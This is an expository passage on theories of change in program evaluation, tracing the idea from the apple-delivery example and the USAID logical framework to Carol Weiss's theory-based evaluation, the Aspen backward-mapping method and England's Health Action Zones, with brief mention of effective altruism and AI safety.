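# Theories of Change: From Program Evaluation to Effective Altruism and AI Safety

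## What a theory of change is

A theory of change is an explicit account of how people expect an activity to bring about a stated goal, including each causal step and the assumptions it depends on. The FAO (2022), the United Nations' food and agriculture agency, puts it in one sentence: if we do X, the effect will be Y, because of certain processes in between. Most of the difficulty lies in those processes. A ministry that pays for school meals in the hope of better exam results already has an implicit theory of change, even if nobody has written it down. Writing it down lets other people check it, and one of them may know that a step is false.

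The tool comes from program evaluation, the practice of finding out whether social programs work. In *Theories of Change in Reality*, Koleros, Adrien and Tyrrell (2024) say it is more than fifty years old and has spread from evaluation into the design and management of programs. Planners use it to decide what to do, managers use it to decide what to measure while a program runs, and evaluators use it afterwards to work out why the program did or didn't get results. More recently, charities that compare whole causes with one another, and groups that work on the risks of artificial intelligence, have adopted it for goals much further off than exam results.

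### The apple program

Funnell and Rogers (2011), in *Purposeful Program Theory*, a textbook by two evaluators working in Australia, explain the idea with an invented program. It takes the proverb about an apple a day at its word and delivers seven apples a week to each participant, in order to improve their health. An evaluator could compare deliveries at one end with health at the other and ignore everything between, which the trade calls a black box evaluation. Their opening chapter, *The Essence of Program Theory*, fills the box with a plausible chain. Delivery puts fresh fruit within reach, participants eat it, the vitamin C in their diet goes up, and their health improves:

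apples delivered → apples eaten → more vitamin C → better health

Each arrow is a link, one causal step from one stage to the next. The stages have standard names. Inputs are the resources the program uses, such as money, apples, a van and a driver. The activity is packing and delivering the apples. The output is what the program directly produces, here seven apples on a doorstep every week. Outcomes are the changes in people that the output is meant to cause, such as eating the apples and getting more vitamin C. The impact is the final change that justifies the program, which is better health than the participants would have had without the apples.

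The distinction between outputs and outcomes matters most in practice. The OECD's *Glossary of Key Terms in Evaluation and Results-Based Management for Sustainable Development* (2024), the closest thing the aid world has to a common dictionary, places outputs within the control of the team that runs the program. The team can deliver apples to a doorstep (an output), but whether anyone eats them (an outcome) depends on the people who live there.

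Beyond that border every link rests on assumptions. Rogers (2014), in *Theory of Change*, a brief for UNICEF, defines these as conditions that the program needs but that its staff do not control. Evaluators also need indicators, observations that they take as a sign that a stage has been reached. For the apple program, one of each per link might look like this:

| Link | Assumption | Indicator that the link held |
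|---|---|---|
| Delivered → eaten | Participants like apples and do not give them away | Apples eaten per week, from a food diary |
| Eaten → more vitamin C | Participants do not cut back on other fruit to make room | Vitamin C level in a blood sample |
| More vitamin C → better health | Participants were short of vitamin C, and the shortage was making them ill | Days of illness over the following year |

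The OECD glossary warns that an indicator is always an approximation. A food diary records what people report eating, which may make the program look more effective than it is. The number of doctor visits would be the indicator closest to the proverb, but it would be a poor one because visits also fall when the doctor's surgery closes.

The program's success depends heavily on the assumption in the last row. The apples might help participants whose illness comes from a bad diet a lot, but do nothing for those with an infectious disease. If the program includes both groups, the average will show a small benefit that neither group actually gets.

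Even if health does improve, that does not establish that vitamins were the cause. *The Essence of Program Theory* offers other mechanisms that would give the same result. Apple skin contains quercetin, a plant chemical that some research has linked to lower rates of cancer and heart disease. Or perhaps participants eat apples instead of crisps and doughnuts, and lose weight. Each explanation starts with delivering apples and ends with better health, so to distinguish between them an evaluator has to measure something in between, such as vitamin C levels or the amount of junk food people eat.

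The difference matters when someone wants to copy the program in a country where apples are scarce. If the benefit comes from vitamin C, other fruit will work too. If it comes from quercetin, red onions are a good substitute, but apple juice probably isn't. If the apples help by displacing doughnuts, any low-calorie snack might work. Someone who knows only that the program worked has to copy all of it, including the apples, because any part they leave out might be the one that mattered.

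There is a case for evaluating a program without examining how it works. *Carol Weiss and Program Theory*, a post on an evaluator's blog, cites the philosopher Michael Scriven's argument that a buyer who finds that one car beats another on every criterion doesn't need to look under the bonnet. That seems right for judging a finished product, but it is much less help to anyone who wants to repair a program, expand it or move it somewhere else, which are the usual reasons for commissioning an evaluation.

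### Logic models and logical frameworks

People often call two other documents theories of change. A logic model is a one-page picture of a program as a row of inputs, activities, outputs, outcomes and impact. The Kellogg Foundation's *Logic Model Development Guide*, written for American nonprofits, calls it "a picture of how your program works". For the apple program, it would be a row of five boxes joined by arrows. A logical framework, or logframe, sets out similar content in a table, which originally had four rows and four columns. Each row covers one level of objective, and the columns give the objective itself, its indicators, the means of verification (where the evidence will come from) and the assumptions. The entries in one row for the apple program might be "participants eat the apples", "apples eaten per week", "food diaries" and "participants like apples".

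A theory of change explains why each step in a logic model should lead to the next. Someone can draw a logic model with an arrow from "apples eaten" to "improved health" without knowing how eating apples improves health. Funnell and Rogers consider such diagrams "not much of a theory" because they name an intermediate step without explaining it.

That is the clearest way to separate the three, but practitioners do not keep to it. Rogers (2008) counted at least six other names for much the same idea, including programme logic, intervention logic, theory-driven evaluation and impact pathway analysis. The term "theory of change" also has wide and narrow senses, and Rogers has used both. The 2014 UNICEF brief uses it for any account of how activities lead to results, so a logframe is one way of presenting a theory of change. The 2011 textbook uses it only for the process by which people change.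 Some health campaigns, for example, rely on the idea that people change their behaviour when they come to believe that others behave differently. The textbook calls what the campaign does to start that process, such as recruiting peer mentors, the "theory of action", and the two together the "program theory".

Other sources define a theory of change differently. The EEF's *Theory of Change and logic model guidance* (2022), written for people who evaluate school programs in England, treats the theory of change as the program's story and the logic model as a visual version of that story. The Center for Human Environments' *Theory of Change Technical Papers* (2003) include a method in the definition. Planners begin with the long-term goal and work back to the conditions that must come before it, which is called backward mapping, or backchaining among effective altruists. By that definition,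 a group that starts with what it already does and then looks for a goal to fit has not made a theory of change.

The stage names also mean different things in different sources. Funnell and Rogers's first diagram lists "apples eaten" as an output because it treats delivery as a process. Under the OECD's definitions, it would be an outcome. The OECD counts new knowledge and skills among a program's outputs, whereas ALNAP's *Glossary*, from a network of humanitarian agencies, lists only products, goods and services. If two organisations ran the same training course, one might report what the trainees learned as an output and the other as an outcome. Anyone who compared their results by these labels would think the second had achieved more.

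### Counterfactual, attribution and contribution

Better health after a year of apples proves little on its own, because some participants would have recovered anyway. The counterfactual is what would have happened without the program. Nobody can observe it, so evaluators look for a substitute, such as a comparison group. Suppose 200 people sign up, and a lottery gives 100 of them apples and puts the other 100 on a waiting list. After a year, 60 people in the apple group are in good health, compared with 50 on the waiting list. If the groups were alike at the start and chance did not produce the gap, the impact is about 10 more people in good health, because about 50 of the 60 would have been in good health without the apples.

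Attribution is a claim about how much of a result a program caused, in this case 10 of the 60. The program need not have acted alone, as the OECD glossary makes clear, but the claim requires some way of allowing for the other causes. Contribution is the weaker claim that the program was one of the causes.

Sometimes only the weaker claim, that a program contributed, makes sense. Imagine that a clinic opens in the same town, and that ten people recover only because they get both the clinic's treatment and the apples. Compared with what would have happened without it, each program caused all ten recoveries, so a funder who adds up the two reports will count twenty. Both programs contributed, but there is no correct way to divide the ten recoveries between them. This situation is unusual for apples and clinics but normal when a dozen organisations press for the same law.

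The word "impact" can mislead in a similar way. The OECD uses it for a program's higher-level effects, intended or not, good or bad. Some evaluators reserve "impact evaluation" for studies that explicitly estimate a counterfactual. A report can therefore describe a program's impact at length without addressing what would have happened otherwise.

Without a comparison group, evaluators have to rely more on evidence about the steps between the program and its result. Theory-based evaluation tests these steps as well as the final result. In one version, contribution analysis, evaluators check whether the steps happened as the theory predicted before crediting the program with a part in the result. In another, process tracing, they take a single case and assess how likely each piece of evidence would be under rival explanations of what happened. These methods can make a claim of contribution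 more or less credible, but they rarely yield a number like the 10 in the apple trial.

### Two ways to fail

Suppose the trial finds no difference between the groups. The staff may not have carried out the program as planned, for example because the driver quit or the apples arrived rotten. Evaluators call this implementation failure. They call it theory failure if the staff did everything in the plan but health did not improve because the plan rested on a false idea of what makes people healthier. The distinction goes back to Edward Suchman in 1967, and Carol Weiss, an American evaluator, later built on it.

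To tell whether the implementation or the theory failed, an evaluator checks each link in the chain in order until one fails. If the apples never arrived, implementation failed. If people ate them but their vitamin C levels didn't rise, the theory failed at an early link. If their vitamin C levels rose but their health didn't improve, it failed at a later one. Even then, the theory may be worth testing again, since the dose could have been too small.

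If the apples arrive but rot in the kitchen, the failure is harder to classify. The staff did their job, so it is not quite a failure of implementation. *The Essence of Program Theory* calls it engagement or adherence failure. It is probably best seen as a failure of the planners' theory about how people would behave, while the theory that the vitamins in apples improve health remains untested. The same chapter also allows for a case in which health improves but vitamin C levels do not. The program has then succeeded even though its theory failed, and a team that looks only at the final result will carry the wrong explanation into its next program.

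The two failures call for different responses. Rogers gives the example of a program that trains officials to develop new policies. If the sessions were badly run, the program should run them better. If the sessions went well but no policy followed because influential organisations opposed it, more or better training would waste money, and the program needs a different strategy.

### Effective altruism and AI

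Three fields outside ordinary program evaluation now depend on this kind of reasoning. Effective altruism is a movement that took shape around 2010. Its members use evidence and argument to try to find out how a given amount of money or time can do the most good, and then act on the answer. They often compare options by expected value, which is the value of each possible result multiplied by its probability, summed over all the results. AI safety is the work of preventing AI systems from causing serious harm, including by acting against the intentions of the people who build and use them. An argument that a particular line of this work would reduce the risk is usually called a "theory of impact". AI governance covers the laws, standards, company rules and international agreements that shape how people develop and use AI, along with the research and advocacy behind them.

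The apple chain is easy to use mostly because of the program it describes, not the diagram. The chain has three links, and anyone can track the early stages within months using a food diary and a blood test. Hundreds of people can take part, so evaluators can use people on a waiting list to estimate the counterfactual. The human body will handle vitamin C next year much as it does now, and no one is trying to stop the participants from eating. Funnell and Rogers reserve the word "simple" for programs with a single agency in charge and a well-understood causal process that works in much the same way everywhere, and they think most programs are not like that. They also warn that a bad program theory can lead people to focus on what is easy to measure instead of what is important.

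A paper on AI safety meant to help avert a disaster ten years from now has hardly any of the apple program's advantages. A campaign for a law has hardly any of them either, and it also has determined opponents. Both can still have a theory of change with boxes and arrows as neat as the apple program's. What must be true of the world for such a theory to be a good guide to action?

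## The logical framework in foreign aid, 1969 to the 1990s

In 1969 the US Agency for International Development (USAID), then the main American aid agency, asked consultants to examine how it evaluated its projects. They found three faults, which they later described in Practical Concepts Incorporated's *The Logical Framework* (1979), a guide for aid managers. First, planning was vague. Projects had several objectives, often with no clear connection to their activities, and nobody had described what success would look like. Second, responsibility was unclear. Managers had to justify their projects by ultimate benefits such as higher incomes, but so much outside their control affected those benefits that they accepted responsibility for no results. Third, without agreed targets, evaluators relied on their own ideas of what was good, and their findings led to arguments instead of better projects.

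The consultants responded with the logical framework. Its main designers, Leon Rosenberg and Lawrence Posner, drew on the scientific method and on the management of early satellite launches and the Polaris missile submarine. Their four-by-four table has changed little since. Much of the later debate has been about whether a method with that background suits aid work in villages and ministries.

### Levels, hypotheses and assumptions

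The table's four levels are inputs (which here include activities), outputs, purpose and goal. The purpose is the reason for producing the outputs, and the goal is a broader objective that the project serves alongside other projects. In today's terms, the purpose is roughly an outcome and the goal is roughly the impact. In a school project, the outputs might be a building and trained teachers, the purpose better education, and the goal enough skilled workers for local industry.

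Rosenberg and Posner treated each step up the table as a hypothesis: if inputs, then outputs; if outputs, then purpose; if purpose, then goal. The guide's homely example is a commuter who expects to reach the office on time by catching the eight o'clock bus. That will happen only if the bus doesn't break down and the traffic keeps moving, so the full hypothesis has to include those conditions:

outputs + assumptions → purpose

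The results at each level, together with the assumptions at that level, must be sufficient to achieve the next. If a goal also depends on other projects, planners list them in the assumptions column. The sufficiency requirement makes a plan refutable. If a project delivers its outputs and every assumption holds, but it still doesn't achieve its purpose, the planners left something out or had the wrong theory. Success is weaker evidence for the theory, because something nobody listed may have caused it. Practical Concepts Incorporated therefore told evaluators to look for unplanned causes even when a project had worked.

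The boundary between outputs and purpose also determined what managers were accountable for. The guide calls everything below it the "manageable interest". A competent manager with the agreed resources can be fairly sure of producing the outputs, and has to explain any failure to do so. Achieving the purpose is less certain, so the manager only has to do what a reasonable person would do to achieve it. *Project Design & Evaluation Concepts*, a set of seminar materials from the 1970s by Practical Concepts Incorporated, calls a manager who predicts that the outputs will achieve the purpose a "development scientist", accountable for the quality of the analysis but not for the result.

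This gave managers a reason to be candid, since they could report a failed assumption without taking the blame. But under the guide, managers are also expected to tell their superiors when the outputs aren't having the predicted effect, and the guide acknowledges that such a report might get the project closed. A manager judged on outputs has little to gain from sending it.

### The rice project

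The guide's main example is a rice project in the "Northeastern Region" of a country that counts money in baht and land in rai, which points to Thailand. Practical Concepts Incorporated developed it over several drafts, of which this is a shortened version of the last:

| Level and objective | Indicators | Means of verification | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Goal:** small farmers earn more | Income rises from 70 to 110 baht a year between 1976 and 1978 | Sales, market price and tax figures | Inflation stays at or below 12% a year |
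| **Purpose:** small farmers grow more rice | 30,000 farmers with 7 rai or less raise yields by 50% between October 1976 and October 1978, with no loss of quality | Harvest records, surveys | The rice price holds up; the market absorbs the extra rice; none spoils in storage |
| **Outputs:** a seed and fertiliser distribution system, trained farmers, a credit system | 10 distribution centres and 35,000 trained farmers by December 1978; 8 million baht in loans to 25,000 small farmers by 1978 | Project and credit records, spot checks | Advisers supervise the use of fertiliser; 10 inches of rain fall between May and October each year; soya seed does not get cheaper and tempt farmers away |
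| **Inputs:** build storage, recruit and train farmers, hire a credit specialist | Months of work and money for each activity | Project manager's records | Farmers will try new methods; the project can hire 150 advisers locally |

The planners begin at the top. They estimate what a farmer needs to earn for the extra work to be worthwhile, then how much rice he must sell and at what price, then how much he must grow, and finally what the project will cost. This is backward mapping, though they don't call it that. They then work back up from the money they have to see whether it can produce the results.

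Each target should have a quantity, a quality and a time. "Production increased" would be true if a single farmer grew 2% more rice, so the purpose indicator specifies how many farmers must grow how much more rice, and by when. It also includes a condition on quality, so a larger but worse harvest doesn't count as success.

The goal shows why the assumptions matter as much as the targets. Inflation of 12% a year would raise prices by about 25% over two years. A small farmer whose income rose from 70 to 110 baht would still be about 25% better off in real terms. But the full table also has a target for the average farmer, whose income would rise from 100 to 130 baht, a real gain of less than 4%. The guide tells planners to specify real income if that is what they mean, but its own table relies on an assumption about inflation instead.

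The example has other flaws. The project has until December 1978 to train the farmers and build the distribution centres, but yields must rise by October, so a manager could meet both output targets on time and still be too late for the harvest. Another output indicator requires 98% of trained farmers to use the new techniques properly, but that is surely up to the farmers.

The guide's best example is rainfall. In an early draft of the project, the planners assume only that rainfall will be "adequate", which is too vague to check. They have to find out how much rain the crop needs, and when. (The guide's table gives 10 inches for the whole season, but its text gives an average of 12 inches a month.) Climate records then show that in 8 of the last 20 years, less than 8 inches of rain fell in June and July. The assumption fails, so the planners need a remedy. The project could build an irrigation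 system if it has the resources, or another project could build one. Otherwise the planners can lower the target for yields, or drop the project and spend the money elsewhere.

Political assumptions also need to be specific. "Equipment available on time" doesn't help a manager decide what to watch. If the most likely cause of delay is a dock strike, a better version is that the government and the dockers' union will sign a contract by 28 June 1982. The manager can then follow the negotiations and change the plan if they go badly.

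Rainfall is unusually easy to check as an assumption because past rain is a reasonable guide to future rain and the records exist, whereas nobody has twenty years of records on whether these farmers will try new methods. The consultants also had no formula for combining assumptions, although they warned that several moderately doubtful ones were a danger signal.

### Spread to other donors

USAID tested the framework in 1970 and introduced it in 30 country programs that year and the next. *The Logical Framework* (MacArthur 1993), a review by a British specialist in project planning, describes its later spread. USAID required a logframe for technical assistance projects from 1971 and for all its projects from 1974. Canada decided to use it worldwide in 1975, the UN's development agencies adopted it, and Britain made it compulsory in the mid-1980s. The World Bank resisted it; its staff said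 they already thought in terms of a hierarchy of objectives, but feared that a "recipe" would become an intellectual straitjacket.

According to *Logical Frameworks*, a critical history by a development scholar in The Hague (Gasper, 2000), they too gave way in the mid-1990s, as did Sweden's aid agency. By then nearly every aid funder used logframes, and most required them, as many would later require theories of change. Funders had good reason to like them, because a busy official could grasp a project from one page, and a fixed form is easier to enforce than a general instruction to think clearly.

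The main use of the framework changed as it spread. Rosenberg and Posner wanted to give evaluators something definite to compare results with, but USAID soon found that having to write down a purpose and a goal also improved its plans. When Britain reviewed its first year with the framework, the reviewer listed usefulness for later evaluation as a secondary benefit.

USAID's *The Logical Framework*, a 1973 paper suggesting changes to the form, called the method ethically and technically neutral and did not claim that a completed table proved a project was a good idea. The method gave no guidance on who should benefit from a project, and no assurance that another project wouldn't do more good. The paper also offered an optional column for checking assumptions, and a layout that placed each assumption between two levels, because an assumption affects the link between them, not the target itself.

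Germany made the biggest change. Its technical cooperation agency, GTZ, introduced a method called ZOPP in 1983 and made it compulsory in 1986. The letters stand for the German for "objectives-oriented project planning". Under the original American method, planners could fill in the table alone at a desk. ZOPP put a series of group discussions before it, with an outside moderator:

1. The group identifies everyone whom the problem affects.
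2. It agrees on a core problem and draws a "problem tree", with causes below the problem and effects above it.
3. It turns each problem into an objective, so that "farmers cannot get credit" might become "farmers can get credit".
4. It compares different routes up the resulting tree and chooses one.
5. It copies that route into the table, then adds assumptions, indicators and costs.

In the last step, the group may find what practitioners called a "killer factor", an outside condition so unfavourable that the project needs a new design or should not go ahead. Following these steps is clearly better than starting with the boxes, because the group has to consider alternatives before choosing a project.

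GTZ staff reported mixed results. Many said ZOPP had brought clearer objectives and more openness. But teams often skipped the analysis of who was affected, or did it and ignored the findings. For a long time, only people from GTZ headquarters attended the crucial first workshop. Staff came to treat the finished tables as blueprints, and local partners seldom kept using the method after the German money and advisers had gone. In 1996–97 GTZ relaunched ZOPP as one set of tools among many, which planners were to use selectively.

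### What went wrong in use

Many of the faults that Gasper describes come from how people filled in the table. In "box-filling", they entered relevant-sounding text in each cell without asking whether one row would lead to the next. In "lock-frame", they never changed the table afterwards. In "jamming", they squeezed a long causal story into four levels, so that a few training courses seemed to lead almost directly to national prosperity.

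Good evidence supports these complaints, much of it from the agencies themselves. MacArthur cites an internal USAID review of 263 project evaluations from 1984, which found many cases where the original assumptions no longer applied but nobody had revised them. Officials in Washington and London often completed the logframe only after they had designed the project. Basil Cracknell, who reviewed the British experience, thought an agency that used logframes only in this way should give them up.

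Even USAID's teaching materials contained some of these errors. *The Logical Framework*, a short training summary Ramey wrote for the agency, explains the method with a 1976 table for a $40.2 million rural water project in Pakistan. The outputs include 100,000 handpumps, and the purpose is that people use more clean water and keep using it. The table lists completed facilities as one sign that the project has achieved its purpose, but these are an output, and the 1979 guide specifically warns against using outputs as proof of the purpose. The table also lists as an assumption that clean water will improve health as expected. The project depends on this theory, and putting it in the assumptions column makes it look like an outside condition, such as the weather.

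Gasper thinks the layout encouraged this. Assumptions come last in the table, so users reached them already tired from working out indicators. He also thinks the assumptions column reflects American engineering and management in the late 1960s, when planners could presume conditions were mostly favourable and list the few things that might go wrong. There is no obvious limit to what might go wrong in a country with a collapsing economy and unpaid officials.

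The assumptions also depend on who writes the table. MacArthur points out that a donor may make assumptions about what the host government will do, the government about donors and farmers, and the farmers about other groups. In practice the donor's version counted. Some charities in poorer countries kept one set of goals for themselves and others for their various funders.

Indicators could also cause "tunnel vision", or blindness to effects outside the stated objectives. If the rice project's fertiliser ran off and killed the fish in nearby ponds, the table would have no cell for it. Targets can also corrupt the work they are meant to measure. Gasper cites police forces that were judged by the number of crimes they solved and found it easier to invent crimes and solve them on paper.

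A logframe also doesn't require a counterfactual. The rice project compares yields in 1978 with yields in 1976, so two wet years could make a useless training course look successful. As a safeguard, the guide recommends using enough indicators to rule out other plausible explanations, but good rain would raise yields and probably improve quality as well. Gasper gives the example of an American employment-planning project in Jamaica whose goal indicator was the national unemployment rate. Forces much stronger than the project affected that rate. He suggests following the people the project dealt with and comparing their employment with that of similar people outside it.

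### An experiment or a contract

Better training could reduce most of these faults. Gasper's more serious objection is that people running public programs often don't know enough about cause and effect to fill in the table honestly. Engineers building a submarine can rely on well-tested physics and a clear chain of command, while aid projects usually have several organisations with different aims and much weaker evidence about which actions produce which results.

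Gasper allows exceptions. If trials in one district establish that iodine supplements reduce child deaths where iodine is scarce, he accepts the argument that a program in another such district needs to check only that people receive the supplements. The body's response to iodine doesn't change much between districts, so the trial evidence applies in both. Evidence about policing or institution-building is much less likely to apply elsewhere.

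The inventors of the logframe knew about this problem. In its seminar materials, Practical Concepts Incorporated admits that social and economic development is too complex for statements of the form "A1 and A2 cause B", and that planners more often know only that some actions tend to go with some results. The firm proposed treating every project as an experiment, so that people could learn from a project even if it produced its outputs but did not achieve its purpose.

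But the 1979 guide also compares the logframe to a contract, with the outputs as deliverables and the assumptions as the clause that excuses a contractor for events beyond its control. A logframe can't easily be both an experiment and a contract, because experimenters should change their hypothesis when the evidence goes against it, while a party to a contract should deliver what it promised. Gasper found that funders treated the logframe as a contract when they did not trust the people they paid. This caused the most trouble for projects that depended on how local people would respond, because nobody could specify the steps in advance. By the early 1990s Britain was calling these "process" projects, as opposed to "blueprint" ones, and let staff write a new logframe after each review.

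Defenders of the logframe replied that even a flawed logframe was better than none. Before it was introduced, an official might have to search a long document to find out what a project was for, and might still not find out. They also blamed the faults on careless users. The framework sometimes helped the people it might have been expected to exclude. For example, social planners at the British aid ministry used the assumptions column to raise questions that engineers and economists had previously been able to ignore.

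Gasper partly agrees. He thinks a logframe can be useful as a sketch, especially for a small, straightforward project, but not as a binding design for a complicated one. To those who say that users just need more training, he replies in the logframe's own terms that any plan to introduce the method assumes an organisation has the time, skill and commitment to use it well. In some organisations that assumption is false, and no amount of training will make the plan work.

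His distinction between a sketch and a binding design seems right, but the evidence on both sides is thin. Gasper complains that funders were slow to evaluate the method systematically. Agencies rarely asked for evidence that the method worked, though they required evidence of results from their projects. The debate relied mostly on agency reviews, interviews and practitioners' experience.

### Evaluation theory before 1990

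Evaluators inside the United States developed similar ideas over the same period. University of Wisconsin Extension's *Background Information on Logic Models* traces the logic model to work by Edward Suchman in 1967 and Carol Weiss in 1972. Suchman's work was also the source of the distinction between theory failure and implementation failure. In 1976 Claude Bennett proposed seven levels of evidence for judging Extension programs, through which American universities offer practical education to farmers and other members of the public. Joseph Wholey's *Evaluation: Promise and Performance* (1979) is usually cited as the first publication to use the term "logic model". Wholey also developed ways to check whether a program was ready for evaluation.

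The consultants of 1969 would have recognized the need for such a check. Evaluators told to measure a program's impact kept finding that its goals were vague, that its staff were not running it in a way that could achieve them, or that the program did not really exist. They were also looking for new ways to study causes, and in 1990 Huey Chen published an account of what he called theory-driven evaluation.

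## Theory-based evaluation and the nonprofit logic model, 1993 to 2004

When Chen published his account of theory-driven evaluation in 1990, American foundations were beginning to pay for programs that standard evaluation could not handle. These "comprehensive community initiatives" tried to reduce poverty across a whole neighbourhood. One initiative might work on schools, health care, housing, social services and local business at once, under a board of residents, officials and business people. The Ford Foundation, the Annie E. Casey Foundation and the Pew Charitable Trusts all sponsored them.

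Comprehensive community initiatives served everyone in a neighbourhood, so evaluators couldn't use other residents as a control group. Randomly assigning whole neighbourhoods would have required far more of them than any foundation was funding, and Connell and Kubisch ruled this out as unfeasible in *Applying a Theory of Change Approach to the Evaluation of Comprehensive Community Initiatives* (1998). The initiatives also changed as they went along. When asked what they would be doing in the fifth year, staff commonly answered, "Ask us in the fourth year, and we'll tell you."

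Official statistics were not much help either. Suppose an initiative finds jobs for 100 extra people in a neighbourhood of 10,000 adults. Those 100 people benefit, but the employment rate rises by only one percentage point, which a factory closure could reverse in a week. Nobody knew how many years to wait before looking for an effect, and few agencies collected figures for the exact streets an initiative covered.

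Evaluators could describe what the staff did and say little about results, force the initiative into a method designed for simpler programs, or put off the evaluation until the initiative was "mature". Connell and Kubisch thought the field needed something better than any of these.

### Fifteen steps to a job

Weiss, in *Nothing as Practical as Good Theory*, suggested in 1995 that evaluators should test the reasoning behind an initiative one step at a time. She explained the method with a much simpler program, which trains disadvantaged young people for work. It teaches them a trade, along with habits such as arriving on time and getting on with a supervisor, and expects them to find jobs. Between the training and the jobs Weiss counted 15 steps:

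1. The program offers training for attractive occupations in places that people can get to.
2. News of it reaches the young people it is for.
3. They sign up.
4. They attend regularly.
5. Those who need a stipend, and perhaps child care, get it.
6. The trainers teach marketable skills well.
7. The trainers turn up regularly and give supportive advice.
8. The trainees learn the skills and work habits.
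9. They absorb the knowledge and come to share the values behind it.
10. They look for jobs.
11. Jobs with adequate pay exist in the fields they trained for.
12. Employers hire them.
13. They do the work well.
14. Their employers support them.
15. They stay, and become regular workers with good earnings.

The program's staff control perhaps five of these. The rest depend on the trainees, on employers and on the state of the economy. Weiss knew of programs that had failed at many different points, through poor teaching, erratic attendance, skills that no local employer wanted, or trainees who found jobs and soon left them. She thought this was why the gains were so small. In the best cases, employment was perhaps 5 to 10 percent higher among participants than among nonparticipants. Policymakers hailed a San Diego welfare-to-work program as a great success because, after two years, about 6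 percent more of its participants had jobs than in a control group. By the fifth year, some of that difference had faded.

The list also shows that the program assumes young people are out of work because they lack skills and good habits. The cause might instead be too few entry-level jobs, a lack of child care or transport, or illegal work that pays better. If jobs are scarce, a program could succeed at every step through step 10 and still fail at step 11.

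Weiss gave four reasons for evaluating programs this way. One was that evaluators cannot study everything, and listing a program's steps shows them which ones are still in doubt. For example, evaluators of smoking-cessation programs measure only how many people quit, because medical research has already shown that quitting improves health.

Another expected benefit of theory-based evaluation was that researchers could combine findings from studies that tested the same assumption. American anti-poverty programs had relied on much the same assumptions since the early 1960s, but their evaluators had used such different measures and methods that nobody could easily combine the findings.

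Weiss also thought that staff would benefit from having to agree on a theory. She imagined a preschool teacher who believes in unconditional affection, working under a supervisor who wants children to earn approval by learning their numbers and colours. Either approach might be right, but the two may cancel each other out.

Her last reason was political. People argue about poverty by telling causal stories, for example that the jobs have disappeared or that welfare services make people dependent. Weiss hoped that an evaluation that tests such a story might change more minds than one that rates a single program good or bad, but she acknowledged that evaluators had carried out too few large theory-based evaluations to justify grand promises.

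She then tried the method on the community initiatives. She drew seven assumptions from their planning documents, several of which look doubtful once written down. One was that about half a million dollars a year could make a significant difference to a neighbourhood, although the War on Poverty of the 1960s had spent far more. The initiatives also expected local agencies to coordinate their services, although every study she knew of had found it extremely hard to get agencies and their workers to do so. And they assumed that services for adults would help children, but a mother who gets a job through the program may have to leave her children with a neglectful relative.

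A program can also work in more than one way. Counselling might help a young woman because she comes to understand her situation, sees the counsellor as a role model, gets practical advice about money, or is referred to someone more useful. Weiss advised evaluators to follow several such routes at once and drop one only when the evidence showed that its effects had faded. All four routes could operate together, so they are not rival explanations. Following them doesn't rule out a real rival, such as a hiring boom in which she would have found a job anyway.

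### What Weiss expected to go wrong

Weiss warned of four problems, the first of which was getting practitioners to state their theory. Many work by intuition and dislike analysing their work. Those who try may find that they disagree with their colleagues about what the program is for. Publishing the theory is also politically risky, because even a well-meant explanation of why a neighbourhood is poor can offend its residents.

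Measurement would be difficult too. Evaluators can easily count trainees, but it is much harder to tell whether caseworkers have stopped enforcing their agency's rules and started advocating for their clients. Weiss suspected that evaluators would never be able to quantify some steps.

Her third worry was that the theories would be too loose to test. If the prediction is that "residents will become more involved", evaluators could count one well-attended meeting as confirmation and say of a badly attended one that it was too soon to tell. Weiss wanted a statement of what each theory did and did not assume, so that evaluators could decide in advance which findings would count against it. This seems the most serious of the four worries, because an evaluator can do everything else well and still learn nothing from testing a vague theory.

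The last problem was how to interpret the results. Even if a theory fits the facts in one town, the program may have succeeded partly because of local conditions that nobody measured. Another town that copies the program without those conditions will not get the same result.

### Backward mapping

The Aspen Institute, which had published Weiss's essay, turned her idea into a planning method through its roundtable on community initiatives. Andrea Anderson, who ran sessions for it, found that simply asking people to state their assumptions "produced a lot of blank stares". The roundtable therefore broke the job into five steps:

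1. Agree on a long-term goal.
2. Work backward from it to the preconditions, the things that must be true before the goal can come about.
3. Choose the activities that will produce those preconditions.
4. Pick indicators for each precondition.
5. Write a short narrative that explains the whole theory.

Step 2 is backward mapping. The planners of the rice project also started from their goal, but the Aspen method places more emphasis on conditions the group cannot bring about itself. If the goal is for every child to be ready for school, one precondition is that the children are healthy and immunised. A small charity can't arrange that, so it has to find a partner who can. Some preconditions, such as a stable economy, are beyond any single initiative. Anderson came to see the exercise as a way of managing expectations, because a group learns from it how little of what it needs is under its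 control.

People who start with what they already do can usually think of some route from there to a worthy goal, even if their work is only a small part of what the goal requires. Anderson also used the method to distinguish a theory of change, which covers all the preconditions, from a logic model, which shows how one program will produce one of them. A single theory of change might therefore need a dozen logic models.

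Connell and Kubisch, writing for the same roundtable, found that the intermediate steps were the hardest part of a theory of change to specify. Long-term goals are usually too broad to provoke an argument, and the first activities are easy to name, but there was little research on what connects them. Political disagreement also begins with the intermediate steps. Everyone wants children to do better at school, but the steps that would achieve it may involve new job descriptions and layoffs.

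They proposed three tests for a theory of change. It should be plausible, meaning that evidence and common sense suggest the activities will lead to the outcomes. It should be doable with the money, people and political support available. If the money falls short and nobody can raise more, the planners should scale back the outcomes first and then the activities. And it should be testable, meaning specific and complete enough for an evaluator to track.

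A theory can pass the plausibility test at one step and fail it at another. In one of their examples, a community task force gets the local schools to change how they operate, and pupils' results improve. Research supported the link from those changes to better results, but offered much less support for the idea that a task force could bring the changes about.

A theory's plausibility also depends on who helps develop it. To reduce crime, police officers might propose more patrols, urban planners might want to tear down abandoned houses, family therapists might offer support to teenagers in violent homes, and residents might name the drug dealers. Connell and Kubisch recommended drawing on all of them, which probably makes a theory more plausible, but each added approach also adds steps that someone has to measure.

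People can also agree on a word but mean different things by it. A funder and a local director might both commit to "collaboration" between agencies, where the funder means shared staff and pooled budgets and the director means more client referrals. They would then judge the same year's work differently. They would have to settle the difference by the time they divided up the money or chose an indicator.

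### England's Health Action Zones

The method soon had a much larger trial in England. In 1998 the government set up Health Action Zones, local partnerships meant to modernise health services and reduce the gap in health between rich and poor areas. The 26 zones originally planned more than 200 programs and over 2,000 projects. *Strong theory, flexible methods* (Judge and Bauld, 2001) describes the national evaluation's approach to studying them.

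The evaluators asked each zone to explain its local circumstances, what it would do about them, and what it expected to happen as a result. The zones had to write down these expectations in advance, as steps toward their long-term goals, so that the evaluators could later compare them with what happened. Ideally each step would have an indicator, a target population, a threshold for success and a deadline.

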